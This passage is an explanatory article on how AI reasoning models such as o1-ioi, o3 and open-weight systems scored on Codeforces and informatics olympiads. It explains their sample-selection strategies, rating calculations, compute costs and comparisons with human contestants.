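| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 | 0.1% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 | 1% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 | 13% |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93 | 25% |
| o1-ioi with public-test filter | 2092 | 96 | 63% |
| o1-ioi with full selection strategy | 2214 | 98 | 77% |

The extra training added 134 points. The filter added another 285, a large gain for such a simple step, especially since o1-ioi could already run its own programs. Many of its final answers must still have failed the examples in the problem statement, and without the filter each one used up one of the ten submissions. Codex and AlphaCode had benefited from the same filter years earlier.

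The rest of the strategy added 122 points. OpenAI did not report how many samples it drew per problem for the two higher ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better selection and how much from more samples.

Only the 1807 appeared in the September announcement; the two higher ratings followed in February 2025. Including them in a trend requires some care, because GPT-4o (808) and o1 (1673) answered without a contest-specific selection strategy, while AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 and the full o1-ioi system selected their submissions from a larger pool. About 400 of the 1,406 points between GPT-4o's 808 and the full o1-ioi system's 2214 come from the selection strategy.

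### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

The selection strategy relied on the olympiad's partial credit. For every subtask, the team made a separate version of the problem statement that left out the information about the other subtasks, and drew 10,000 samples for it. In the invented problem about the largest sum, one version would limit the list to 1,000 numbers and another would allow 200,000. (In its account of the live contest, the paper gives 10,000 samples per problem. The per-subtask figure appears both in the description of the method and in a later comparison with o3, so it is probably correct.)

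The system then needed inputs for comparing the programs. The model wrote generators, C++ programs that produce random inputs, and the system used them to create 256 inputs per subtask. A faulty generator might produce a list that is too long or a number outside the permitted range, so the model also wrote validators, programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. Requiring all of them to accept it would have let a single faulty validator throw out good inputs.

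Like AlphaCode, o1-ioi's strategy put programs that gave the same output on every test input into one cluster. AlphaCode started with the largest cluster, whereas o1-ioi's strategy also judged the quality of the programs. Each program's score depended on a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and whether it failed the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The penalty makes sense because programs in one cluster behave alike, so if one fails, the others are likely to fail too. The team chose the weights by random search, testing them in simulated submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

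OpenAI had earlier reported that o1 answered 74% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly with one sample per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Answers on that exam are whole numbers, so votes are easy to count. Two correct programs can look completely different, but clustering programs by their output makes it possible to count votes among them.

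The system cycled through the subtasks of a problem, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the highest-scoring cluster. It stopped submitting programs for a subtask once that subtask received full marks. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a project to build open reasoning models, later used a similar procedure to test models on the same olympiad problems, and warned that the procedure might put models without reasoning training at a disadvantage.

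The system also used solved subtasks to check its programs for harder ones. Suppose a slow but correct program has earned full marks in the invented problem when the list is limited to 1,000 numbers. Its outputs on short lists are almost certainly right, so the system can compare them with the outputs of programs written for long lists. If one of those programs wrongly prints 0 for a short list of negative numbers, the system can discard it without using a submission. The system did this whenever a harder subtask allowed every input that a solved one did. Ordinary Codeforces problems give no partial credit, so this step probably contributed little to the rating of 2214.

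### 213 points at the olympiad

The 2024 olympiad took place in Alexandria, Egypt, in early September. A member of its technical committee hosted a portal where OpenAI could submit programs under the contestants' conditions. o1-ioi had ten hours for the six problems, the same total as the students over two contest days, and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile.

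The International Olympiad in Informatics' official statistics list that year's cut-offs as 216.97 points for bronze, 289.31 for silver and 359.71 for gold, so o1-ioi missed a bronze medal by about four points. That is a respectable result, since countries choose their contestants through national competitions, and 189 of the 362 contestants won medals. It also fits the ratings fairly well. A Codeforces rating of 2214 is higher than that of 98% of the site's users, but the olympiad has no large group of casual participants.

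The equal conditions covered time and submissions, but not computing power. OpenAI generated 60,000 programs if it sampled 10,000 per problem, or several times as many if it sampled 10,000 per subtask. It did not disclose the cost of the run.

The team calculated that o1-ioi would have averaged 156 points if it had picked its 50 submissions at random, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the system scored 362.14 points, about 2.4 above the gold threshold.

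### What is in the 362 points

OpenAI published the programs behind the higher score. In a Codeforces post, the user yummy, a member of the company's reasoning team, listed the points for each problem and said the team had checked the scores on a copy of the contest that another user maintained.

| Problem | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nile | 100 |
| Message | 79.64 |
| Tree | 30 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 |
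| Mosaic | 37 |
| Sphinx | 71.5 |
| **Total** | **362.14** |

Even with 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi fully solved only one of the six. The rest of the score was partial credit, and losing almost any subtask would have dropped the total below the gold threshold.

The system's scores also do not follow the order of difficulty for humans. A commenter on the post calculated that 44 points on Hieroglyphs would have been the fourth-best result among the contestants in Alexandria. The system got only 37 points on Mosaic, although several national delegations had objected before the contest that this problem was too easy. The International Olympiad in Informatics' *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024) record that debate and another about similarity to older problems. Poland said that Hieroglyphs strongly resembled a problem from its national olympiad seven years earlier, and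 Italy reported that two of its students had once solved a problem very similar to Mosaic on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. If o1-ioi had seen the older problems in training, this might explain its good result on Hieroglyphs, but it still scored low on Mosaic.

With so many attempts, a wrong program might also pass the tests by luck. A commenter suspected this of the solution to Message, a problem in which one program has to get a message through to another while an adversary tampers with part of each packet. The solution's central idea looked wrong to the commenter, who guessed that one of 10,000 variants had happened to pass. After a closer look, the commenter conceded that the solution was correct.

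### Generating a correct program and recognising it

Among its samples, o1-ioi generated programs worth 362 points, but those it selected within the contest's submission limit scored 213. Random selection would have scored 156. The model's selection method therefore gained 57 of the 206 points between random selection and the best available programs, or a little over a quarter.

A small calculation shows why so much was left. Suppose that one sample in 2,000 solves a certain subtask. Among 10,000 samples there will be about five correct ones, and the chance that there is at least one is over 99%. The chance that 50 randomly chosen submissions include a correct one is

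$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{50}\approx 2.5\%.$$

For an even chance of success, about 1.4% of the submitted programs would have to be correct, so the selection strategy would need to make correct programs about 28 times as common among the submissions as among the samples. Filtering on the public tests helps a lot if most wrong programs fail them, but much less if the wrong programs fail only on large or unusual inputs. Olympiad problem setters choose their hidden tests to catch such programs.

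With 10,000 submissions, the olympiad's hidden tests identify the correct program, so the system doesn't have to. The score of 362 is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could have achieved with those samples, and it is misleading as a contest result. The abstract of El-Kishky's talk *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI* (2024) summarises the outcome as the 49th percentile and, "with enough submissions", gold. That is accurate, but the gold-level score used 200 times the allowed number of submissions.

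According to the minutes of the International Olympiad in Informatics, Jakub Łącki told the assembly when presenting the contest rules that human contestants very rarely reach the submission limit. On the first day, 370 contestants made just over 8,000 submissions for three problems, or about seven per person per problem. A student who has a full solution usually knows why it should work and needs further attempts only to fix errors. o1-ioi had far more candidate programs than any student, but it was much worse at identifying the correct ones.

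In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 olympiad and later coached students for the contest, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the gap. Saengja argues that o1-ioi already "knows" the solutions somewhere in its weights, since a search through 10,000 samples finds them, and that further reinforcement learning could make them appear more often. "Knows" overstates the ability of a model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts. Still, a correct program of dozens of lines is far too unlikely to come up by chance even once in 10,000 samples, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right.

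In September 2024, some contestants doubted that the approach could go much further. One commenter under the post by sberens argued that generating 1,000 solutions and narrowing them down to ten would not work on harder problems, because these take several steps of reasoning and the chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The commenter concluded that this type of AI could not become a grandmaster, which takes a rating of 2400. Like Davis's argument about AlphaCode, this holds only if the model does not improve. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds in about one sample in 1,000, while a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about one in nine.

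Recognition could improve as well. Another contestant asked yummy whether the system did stress testing, a standard technique in which a programmer writes a slow but simple solution and compares its answers with those of the fast one on many small inputs. In reply, yummy pointed to the selection strategy that OpenAI's engineers had designed, and added that it would be "super cool" if a model one day did stress testing without such human rules. Models need that ability in a later olympiad benchmark from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They can write and run their own tests but get no scores during the attempt, so they have to decide for themselves when a program is good enough. OpenAI's next model, o3, wrote slow reference solutions to check its own answers, and with 50 submissions per problem it scored 395.64 on the same six olympiad problems.

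## o3 is rated 2724 from twelve simulated contests

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, three months after it released o1-preview. A chart in the livestream showed a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3 (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). The chart also showed 1891 for o1, which is 218 points above the rating OpenAI had published in September, and 1697 to 2073 for o3-mini, a smaller model, depending on how long it reasoned. OpenAI did not explain the new figure for o1 or say which contests any of the ratings were based on.

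OpenAI's February 2025 paper gives o3 a rating of 2724, which places it in the 99.8th percentile. OpenAI tested an early checkpoint, a version saved before it had finished developing o3. According to the paper, this version would rank among the top 200 active contestants in the world. The previous December, thezvi's *o3 oh my* quoted a post by a user called Deedy that put o3 at about 175th place and gave 2469 as the rating of the median IOI gold medallist. The strongest humans were still far ahead. Korotkevich was rated 3856 at the time, and under the Codeforces formula a lead of 1,132 points means odds of about 680 to one in his favour.

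### The contests and the scoring rules

During training, OpenAI tracked o3's progress mainly on Division 2 problems. When those results became very strong, it built a harder test from contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, all after o3's training data ended. It also searched the training data for similar problems and found none. It left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs, and this was inconvenient to grade. That left twelve contests with 102 problems. Four were restricted to Division 1 and eight were combined rounds, which start with much easier problems, though OpenAI calls all twelve Division 1 contests.

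o3 could make ten submissions per problem, as AlphaCode could. The team ran each submission on the full set of tests, whereas a human sees only the pretest results during a contest. This gave o3 some advantage, since it could try again after failing a test that a human would not have known about. The advantage was probably small. o3 solved 73 problems, 62 of them with its first submission, and for those 62 the extra information made no difference.

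Accounting for time was the harder choice, because a model can work on every problem at once and could submit its easy solutions within minutes. OpenAI removed most of this advantage by giving o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. According to the paper, using o3's real thinking time on a very large cluster of chips would have given it a higher rating.

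This rule is harsh on easy problems. Thousands of weaker contestants solve the first problem of a combined round, and their median time is much longer than a 2700-rated contestant would take. The rule may be generous on hard problems, because the humans who solved one may have skipped others to make time for it. The rule does not ensure that one person could fit all the median times into a single contest. The paper also does not explain how o3 was scored if no human had solved a problem after the same number of failed attempts, which could easily happen on a very hard problem after three failures.

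### From twelve finishing places to one rating

OpenAI used the scores to rank o3 in each contest, then looked for the rating that made these ranks most likely, given the human contestants' ratings. It averaged over the contests so that those with more participants would not dominate.

The paper describes this step only in words, but the mathematics is short. Let $P_j(R)$ be the chance that a contestant rated $R$ places above human $j$, let $n_c$ be the number of humans in contest $c$, and let $b_c$ be the number whom o3 beat. If every contest has equal weight, the logarithm of the likelihood is

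$$\ell(R)=\sum_c\frac{1}{n_c}\left[\sum_{j\text{ beaten}}\log P_j(R)+\sum_{j\text{ ahead}}\log\bigl(1-P_j(R)\bigr)\right].$$

Under the Codeforces formula, the slope of this function is zero when

$$\sum_c\frac{1}{n_c}\left(b_c-\sum_j P_j(R)\right)=0.$$

The best-fitting rating is the one at which o3 should beat the same share of opponents, averaged over the contests, as it actually beat. For a single contest, this is the performance rating described earlier.

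With several contests, the combined fit can handle first places better than averaging separate performance ratings. Suppose a newcomer finishes first in one contest and third in another, both against the earlier field of five opponents rated 2400, 2100, 1800, 1500 and 1200. The win has no finite performance rating, so the two ratings can't be averaged. The combined fit finds the rating at which the expected rank is 2, the mean of first and third, which is about 2280.

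OpenAI checked that the method recovers the known ratings of human contestants. Estimating o3's rating from its solve rate, using the relationship between humans' solve rates and ratings, gave a similar value. But OpenAI published no margin of error. The fit can look more precise than it is because it treats the comparisons with thousands of opponents as independent, even though o3 had only one result per contest. A rough calculation from the problem ratings suggests that if the test were repeated, luck alone would change the number of solved problems by two or three, which would shift the rating by about 70 points.

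### Good Bye 2023

OpenAI drew 1,162 samples for each problem in the test. The paper lists, problem by problem, how many samples were correct and how many submissions failed before o3 solved it. The table below shows one contest, Good Bye 2023, with the maximum points from the round's announcement.

| Problem | Rating | Maximum points | Correct samples (of 1,162) | Failed submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
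| A | 800 | 250 | 1,157 | 0 | solved |
| B | 1000 | 750 | 1,133 | 0 | solved |
| C | 1200 | 1,250 | 1,145 | 0 | solved |
| D | 1700 | 1,500 | 483 | 0 | solved |
| E | 2300 | 2,000 | 6 | 0 | solved |
| F | 2900 | 2,750 | 369 | 2 | solved |
| G | 3500 | 3,750 | 0 | – | missed |
| H1 | 2700 | 2,750 | 1,059 | 0 | solved |
| H2 | 2700 | 1,750 | 1,045 | 0 | solved |

o3 solved everything except G. The eight solved problems were worth 13,000 points at the start of the contest, and o3 received 8,920. The two failed submissions on F account for 100 of the missing points, so the median human times cost it nearly 4,000. In a two-hour round, that corresponds to solving the problems after about 76 minutes on average, if each problem counts in proportion to its points. Without the rule, a model that submitted everything at once would have scored about 12,900.

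The sample counts do not closely follow the problem ratings. More than 90% of the samples were correct on H1, rated 2700, but only 42% on D, rated 1700, and 0.5% on E, rated 2300. The contest itself may partly explain this. xcx0902 (2024), in *Why 'Good Bye 2023' remains RATED?*, complained that it was full of flawed problems, that ChatGPT could solve D, and that contestants could find the answer to H in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If H does rest on a known sequence, a model trained on a great deal of mathematics has an advantage that the 2700 rating doesn't reflect. That cannot explain why about a third of the samples were correct on F, which is rated 2900.

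### Hard problems solved and easier ones missed

Across the twelve contests, o3 solved all 37 problems rated below 2000, 20 of the 21 rated 2000 to 2400, 13 of the 18 rated 2500 to 2900, and 3 of the 26 harder ones. By the Codeforces formula, a contestant rated 2724 would solve about 9 of the 18 problems rated 2500 to 2900 and one of the 26 harder ones, so o3 did somewhat better on hard problems than expected from its rating.

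These counts correct two apparent errors in the paper's list. The last problem of Hello 2024 is listed at 2000, but Codeforces rates it 3500, and nobody solved it during the contest. The last problem of another round is listed at 1900 even though it came after a problem rated 3500, so this is probably the same kind of error. The counts include both problems among the 26 hardest.

o3's one real failure on a problem rated 2000 was on the second problem of Codeforces Round 934. Under the formula, a contestant rated 2724 has a 98% chance of solving it, but only one of o3's 1,162 samples was correct. The next table lists this failure with other surprising results.

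| Contest and problem | Rating | Correct samples (of 1,162) | Failed submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 934, A | 1300 | 116 | 0 | solved |
| Round 947, D | 1700 | 9 | 3 | solved |
| Round 934, B | 2000 | 1 | – | missed |
| Hello 2024, E | 2600 | 6 | 1 | solved |
| EPIC Round, F1 | 2600 | 12 | 8 | solved |
| Round 941, D | 2900 | 690 | 0 | solved |
| Global Round 26, H | 3300 | 138 | 3 | solved |
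| EPIC Round, G | 3400 | 143 | 1 | solved |

o3 got a larger share of its samples right on the problems rated 3300 and 3400 than on the one rated 1300. A problem rating reflects what humans find hard within a contest. It is high if a problem needs an obscure technique or a long program, and neither has to be much of an obstacle for a language model. A problem that needs one unusual observation can be easy for humans and still defeat nearly all of a model's samples. The rating of 2724 is therefore an average over a very uneven set of abilities, and it predicts o3's result on a single problem much less well than it would for a human.

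### What the ranking of samples added

o3 solved two problems even though only six of its 1,162 samples for each were correct. Submitting ten samples at random would have given it a 5% chance of solving each one. OpenAI instead ranked the samples with a learned scoring function and submitted the ten with the highest scores. On problem E of Good Bye 2023, the scoring function put one of the six correct programs first.

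Of the 102 problems, 13 had between 1 and 14 correct samples. o3 solved seven of these, whereas ten random submissions per problem would be expected to solve fewer than one. The six it failed had 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 correct samples, so the ranking usually worked once about one sample in 200 was correct. On F1 of the EPIC Round, however, eight wrong programs still ranked above the first correct one.

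Adding up the sample counts for all 102 problems gives the number o3 would solve under different rules. The last column shows the rating at which the Codeforces formula predicts the same number of solved problems. This rating doesn't account for time, so it is useful for comparing the rows but not for replacing OpenAI's 2724.

| How the submissions are chosen | Problems solved | Matching rating |
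|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 46 | about 2150 |
| Ten random samples | 62 | about 2600 |
| Ten highest-ranked of 1,162 samples | 73 | about 2900 |
| Any correct sample among the 1,162 | 79 | about 3050 |

A perfect choice of samples would have solved 17 more problems than ten random samples, and the ranking solved 11 more, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi's hand-built strategy closed about a quarter of the corresponding gap in points. The contests and units differ, but OpenAI's systems seem to have become much better at recognising correct programs. OpenAI has not described how it trained the scoring function.

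o3's rating of 2724 is 1,051 points above o1's September rating of 1673, which didn't use a selection strategy, but only 510 points above the 2214 of the full o1-ioi system, which did.

### The computation behind the rating

OpenAI drew nearly 119,000 samples in total for the 102 problems. AlphaCode used up to a million per problem, but its samples were short programs, while each o3 sample includes a long chain of thought.

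The company has not published the cost of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives some idea of the scale. It reports an evaluation of o3 on a benchmark of visual puzzles in the same month. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 used 5.7 billion tokens (word fragments) on 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. Each puzzle cost about $4,560 at the price of o1-pro, a costly version of o1 that ARC Prize used as a stand-in because o3 had no public price yet.

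If o3's samples for programming problems were about as long, a single problem took around 65 million tokens. At that price, it would have cost about $5,200, and the whole test over half a million dollars. The assumed length and price could each easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, nobody who paid for o3 as a chat model would have had nearly this much computation for one question. A single sample, which is closer to what a user gets, solves 46 of the 102 problems.

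### A gold-level score on the 2024 olympiad problems

After the 2024 IOI, OpenAI also tested o3 on the contest's six problems, with the official limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 395.64 points, about 36 above the gold threshold. o1-ioi had scored 213 in the live contest and 362.14 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

The procedure was much simpler than o1-ioi's. OpenAI gave o3 the whole problem statement, with no separate versions for the subtasks, and drew 1,024 samples per problem. It then submitted the 50 samples on which the model had used the most computation, without clustering the programs or generating test inputs for them. This took about 6,100 samples in total, roughly a tenth of the lowest possible count for o1-ioi.

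Preferring the samples that took longest makes sense because a long chain of thought is more likely to include checks of the solution. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often stress-tested it against a slow but simple program of its own and could correct any mistake before answering. OpenAI did not measure how much these checks contributed to the score.

o3 learned stress testing through reinforcement learning, without OpenAI's engineers programming it in. This makes sense, because catching errors leads to more correct programs. The paper concludes that scaling up general reinforcement learning works better than hand-building strategies for one kind of contest. The olympiad result supports this more directly than the Codeforces rating does, since the rating also relied on a separate scoring function.

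OpenAI ran this test itself, months after the contest, so the score is not an official olympiad result. o3 is unlikely to have seen the solutions, because its training data ended before December 2023 and the olympiad took place in September 2024.

### Doubts on Codeforces

For several weeks after the announcement, contestants had little more than a bar chart by which to judge the rating. Qingyu posted it on Codeforces the same day, remarking that it was not April 1st. In one of the most popular replies, a user said they would believe the rating only after a test in a live contest. Several users had tried o1 and found it far weaker than its rating of 1891 suggested. One had seen it fail on many of the second problems in Division 2 rounds, which are usually easy. Another discussed a live test of o1-pro, which had solved problems E and F of a recent round but not B, even after several attempts.

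These experiences contradict OpenAI's figures less clearly than they seem to. In the paper, o3 also solved some hard problems and missed some easy ones, and users were judging the models by single answers, which are much weaker than ten selected submissions. The complaint about o1 is still partly fair, because OpenAI put the 1891 rating on its chart without saying how much computation it took.

The user di_z started a petition asking whether the problems were new or old, and whether OpenAI had simulated the contests. It proposed that o3 compete in live rounds, with an engineer pasting in the problems and submitting the model's code, and that OpenAI publish a screen recording afterwards. It also proposed that Codeforces create special accounts for AI systems, which would not affect human ratings. The paper answered the questions by naming the contests and listing the result on every problem,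 but it did not include a live test. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account of when the training data ended and could not rerun the early checkpoint.

Other users asked how such a slow model could finish in time. One estimated from the prices that o3 must be 40 to 100 times slower than o1-pro, which took about three minutes per answer, and concluded that o3 would spend a whole contest on problem A. But the higher cost came mostly from generating more samples, which can run in parallel. In the ARC Prize evaluation, using 1,024 samples instead of six took 172 times the computation but only about ten times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3.

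The most careful objection, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024), accepted the rating but pointed out that Codeforces rewards speed, so a very fast model could perform at 2727 without solving any problem rated near 2700. To test this, raoxj found the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727 in each of eight recent rounds, then worked out which problems would give a model that score if it solved them within the first minute and on the first attempt.

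In Codeforces Round 980, for example, the necessary score was 2,532. A model could reach it by solving the first two problems and having a 69% chance on the third, which was rated 2400. One failed submission per problem raised the necessary chance to 79%, but the model still didn't need the fourth problem. In the rounds restricted to Division 1, problems rated 2100 to 2400 were enough. raoxj concluded that the reasoning skill behind the figure was closer to that of a contestant rated 2200 or 2300. A commenter added that an average contestant with the Master title, given a week for a contest and a proportionally adjusted clock, could probably also perform at 2700.

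The argument about speed was reasonable given what OpenAI had disclosed in December, but its main assumption was wrong. OpenAI had assigned o3 median human submission times, so the rating did not come from submitting easy solutions in the first minute. o3 also solved 11 problems rated 2700 or higher. At least one person who had publicly made the argument withdrew it after reading the appendix and said the result was more impressive than it had first seemed.

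Part of the objection still holds. Even with median human times, o3 worked on all the problems in parallel and never had to drop one to save time for another. Some rounds also test only a narrow range of difficulty. In Codeforces Round 969, o3 solved three of the six problems, none rated above 2300, and the contest counted as much towards its rating as any other.

### The released o3 and o4-mini

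OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, together with o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI's announcement (2025) described o3 as setting a new record on Codeforces. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI* lists ratings of 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini. Both models ran at a high reasoning setting and, according to a later OpenAI chart, had access to tools.

The 13-point difference between the two models is negligible, since it gives o4-mini a 52% chance of placing above o3. The 18-point difference between the released o3 and the paper's checkpoint does not show that the model had become worse. OpenAI did not publish the contests or the number of samples behind the April ratings, so it is unclear whether they come from the same procedure as the paper's rating. Independent tests of related models have produced lower ratings.

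If the April figures are comparable with the earlier ones, o4-mini's result is the more important one. Four months after the announcement of o3, a much cheaper model had reached the same level. It was 646 points above o3-mini, which OpenAI had rated at 2073 without tools. Some of that gain may come from o4-mini's use of tools. The same OpenAI chart includes ratings with and without tools for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights the company published later in 2025. Tools raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller one's from 2230 to 2516. A gain of that size would explain between a quarter and a half of the difference between o3-mini and o4-mini.

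## Olympiad gold medals in 2025 and a score above every human in 2026

The 2025 olympiad opened in Sucre, Bolivia, on 27 July, a little over three months after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI competed again, this time in an online track for AI systems, and scored 533.29 out of 600 points. That was 95 points above the gold threshold of 438.30, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. A year earlier, o1-ioi had scored 213 and missed a bronze medal by about four points.

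### OpenAI's entry in 2025

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) lists the score for each problem. OpenAI's system got full marks on Souvenirs, Festival and Obstacles for a Llama. It lost 7 points on World Map, about 25 on Triple Peaks and 35 on Migrations. The winner, Hengxi Liu, lost points only on Migrations and finished with 591.23.

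According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the system had the same five-hour time limit and 50 submissions per problem as the students. OpenAI said that it also worked without internet access and with only a basic terminal. The company used an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained for the event. The strongest had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

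The selection strategy in 2025 was also much simpler than o1-ioi's, which had relied on generated test inputs, clustering and hand-tuned weights. Another model and a basic heuristic picked the submissions from the ensemble's programs. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by 2026 the model alone could outperform any such procedure.

OpenAI did not disclose how many samples it drew, how much computation it used, or how the heuristic worked. Open systems gained about 200 points on the same problems from sampling and selection, so nobody can tell from the published information how well one of OpenAI's models would have done with a single attempt per problem.

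### What a gold medal means for an AI system

The olympiad did not award OpenAI a medal. Its General Assembly, in which the national delegations vote, confirmed medals only for the official contestants, 28 of whom received gold. When a developer reports a gold medal at the IOI, it means its system scored above the gold threshold.

The organisers treated the AI contest as an experiment. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), one company competed on-site under supervision and four competed remotely, where the organisers could not guarantee the extent of human intervention. The International Committee's minutes instead list two remote companies, which were to start an hour after the students. Under the conditions in IOI (2025), staff would check an on-site entry, while an online entry relied on "the honour system". Online participants had to state that nobody had verified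 or supervised their run for human interaction. They also had to wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing, so that the news would not distract from the students.

The only evidence that no person helped OpenAI's system is the company's own statement, though nothing contradicts it. OpenAI was also one of the olympiad's new sponsors, but this probably didn't affect its score, since software grades the programs. Several delegations were angry that they had heard so little about the AI contest beforehand, but in a straw poll, a solid majority was "mostly okay" with going ahead that year.

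### Gold with open-weight models

Other groups soon reached the gold threshold on the 2025 problems with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They tested these models after the contest, but their results show how much computation and selection a gold score took.

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a selection strategy they call GenCluster. Its first steps are much like those of o1-ioi's strategy. The system samples 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks and groups those that give the same outputs on generated test inputs.

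GenCluster then ranks the groups by their wins in a tournament. The sample with the longest reasoning represents each group and faces ten randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the model reads both programs and selects one as better. GenCluster then submits programs from the top groups in turn, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

This scored 446.75 points, about 8 above the gold threshold. The next table compares it with the winner, the best silver medallist (Maxim Tsoy) and OpenAI's entry.

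| Problem | Hengxi Liu | OpenAI | GenCluster | Maxim Tsoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 100 | 75.29 | 87.66 | 44.83 |
| World Map | 100 | 93 | 72 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Migrations | 91.23 | 65 | 22.09 | 72.89 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 83 | 37 |
| **Total** | **591.23** | **533.29** | **446.75** | **436.72** |

The choice of submissions made a large difference. Samadi and colleagues applied several selection methods to the same pool of samples, always with 50 submissions per problem.

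| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with other samples | 314.22 |
| Tournament between random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament between longest-reasoning representatives, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| The same tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

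AlphaCode had submitted programs from the largest groups first, but here that was no better than choosing at random. On problems where the model rarely finds a correct solution, a common mistake can produce a larger group than the right answer. OpenAI had submitted the o3 samples that used the most computation, which was enough for a gold-level score on the 2024 problems. A similar rule, preferring programs with the longest reasoning, did worse than chance with gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because long reasoning can also mean that the model is confused. That rule was still useful for choosing among programs that behaved alike.

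A repeat of the gold-medal run could score above or below the gold threshold, because the result comes from a single run and the team compared the variants on the same six problems. The upward trend with more samples is better supported. The score rose from 332 with 50 samples per subtask to 447 with 5,000, or about 57 points for each tenfold increase.

It was also expensive. The system generated about 195,000 programs using 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion.

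Other open-weight systems needed fewer samples. Ficek and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model, among those with a gold-level result on the 2025 problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two filters that helped choose the model's 50 submissions. The first removed programs that failed the sample tests or exceeded the length limit. Another DeepSeek model then removed answers that contained an explicit admission of failure.

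*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points, less than one point above the threshold, for a much smaller NVIDIA model. The model wrote 40 candidate programs per round for up to 50 rounds, and each new prompt included the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions. The paper also reports a score of 507.66 within 5,000 samples. At 40 samples per round, that would take 125 rounds, so this score is less clearly within the submission limit.

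### One attempt per problem

The same models score far lower with a single sample per problem. Ficek and colleagues measured single-sample scores for a range of open-weight models on the 2025 problems, averaging over 1,000 runs. The table compares these averages with the scores the models reached through selection or feedback. Nano-CC and Ultra-CC are models the team trained for programming contests.

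| Model | One sample per problem | With sampling and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 223 | 439 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 244 | 447 |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 502 |

In 2025, the bronze threshold was 252 points and the silver threshold was 338. With one sample, gpt-oss-120b would have won no medal, but it reached gold with GenCluster. The best open-weight model the team tested, GLM-5.2 from 2026, averaged 396 points with one sample, enough for silver.

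Single attempts by OpenAI's commercial models also fell short in some tests. On *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark built from recent informatics olympiads, GPT-5 was the best of 34 models. It outperformed most contestants on average but did not match the top medallists.

Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave the later GPT-5.5 three olympiad problems, 81 times each, at a medium reasoning setting. One was Migrations, on which OpenAI's 2025 entry had scored 65. A program sees a tree-shaped network grow one point at a time and may send up to 50 numbers, which a receiver must use to identify two points that are as far apart as possible. The score depends on how many numbers the program sends and how large they are, so a correct but wasteful method earns only partial credit. GPT-5.5 averaged about 25 points on Migrations, 31 on Message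 from 2024 and 67 on a problem from 2022, below the average gold medallist on all three.

In those attempts, the model had one response and no feedback, and the researchers avoided higher reasoning settings because they took too long. The three problems also reward gradual improvement, which probably makes single attempts look worse than they would on an ordinary set of six problems.

### From 130 points to 468 with a small model

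Ficek and colleagues' system, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. The team measured its score on the 2025 problems at each stage, which shows in more detail where the points come from.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Before the contest training, one sample per problem | 130 |
| After learning from 1.2 million worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
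| After one round of 200 samples and 10 submissions | 361 |
| After five such rounds with feedback | 468 |

The worked solutions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model that averages 332 points with one sample. Imitating it added 150 points, while reinforcement learning added only 11. NVIDIA was passing on the skill of a model that someone had already trained, so its result need not contradict OpenAI's finding that scaling up reinforcement learning works best.

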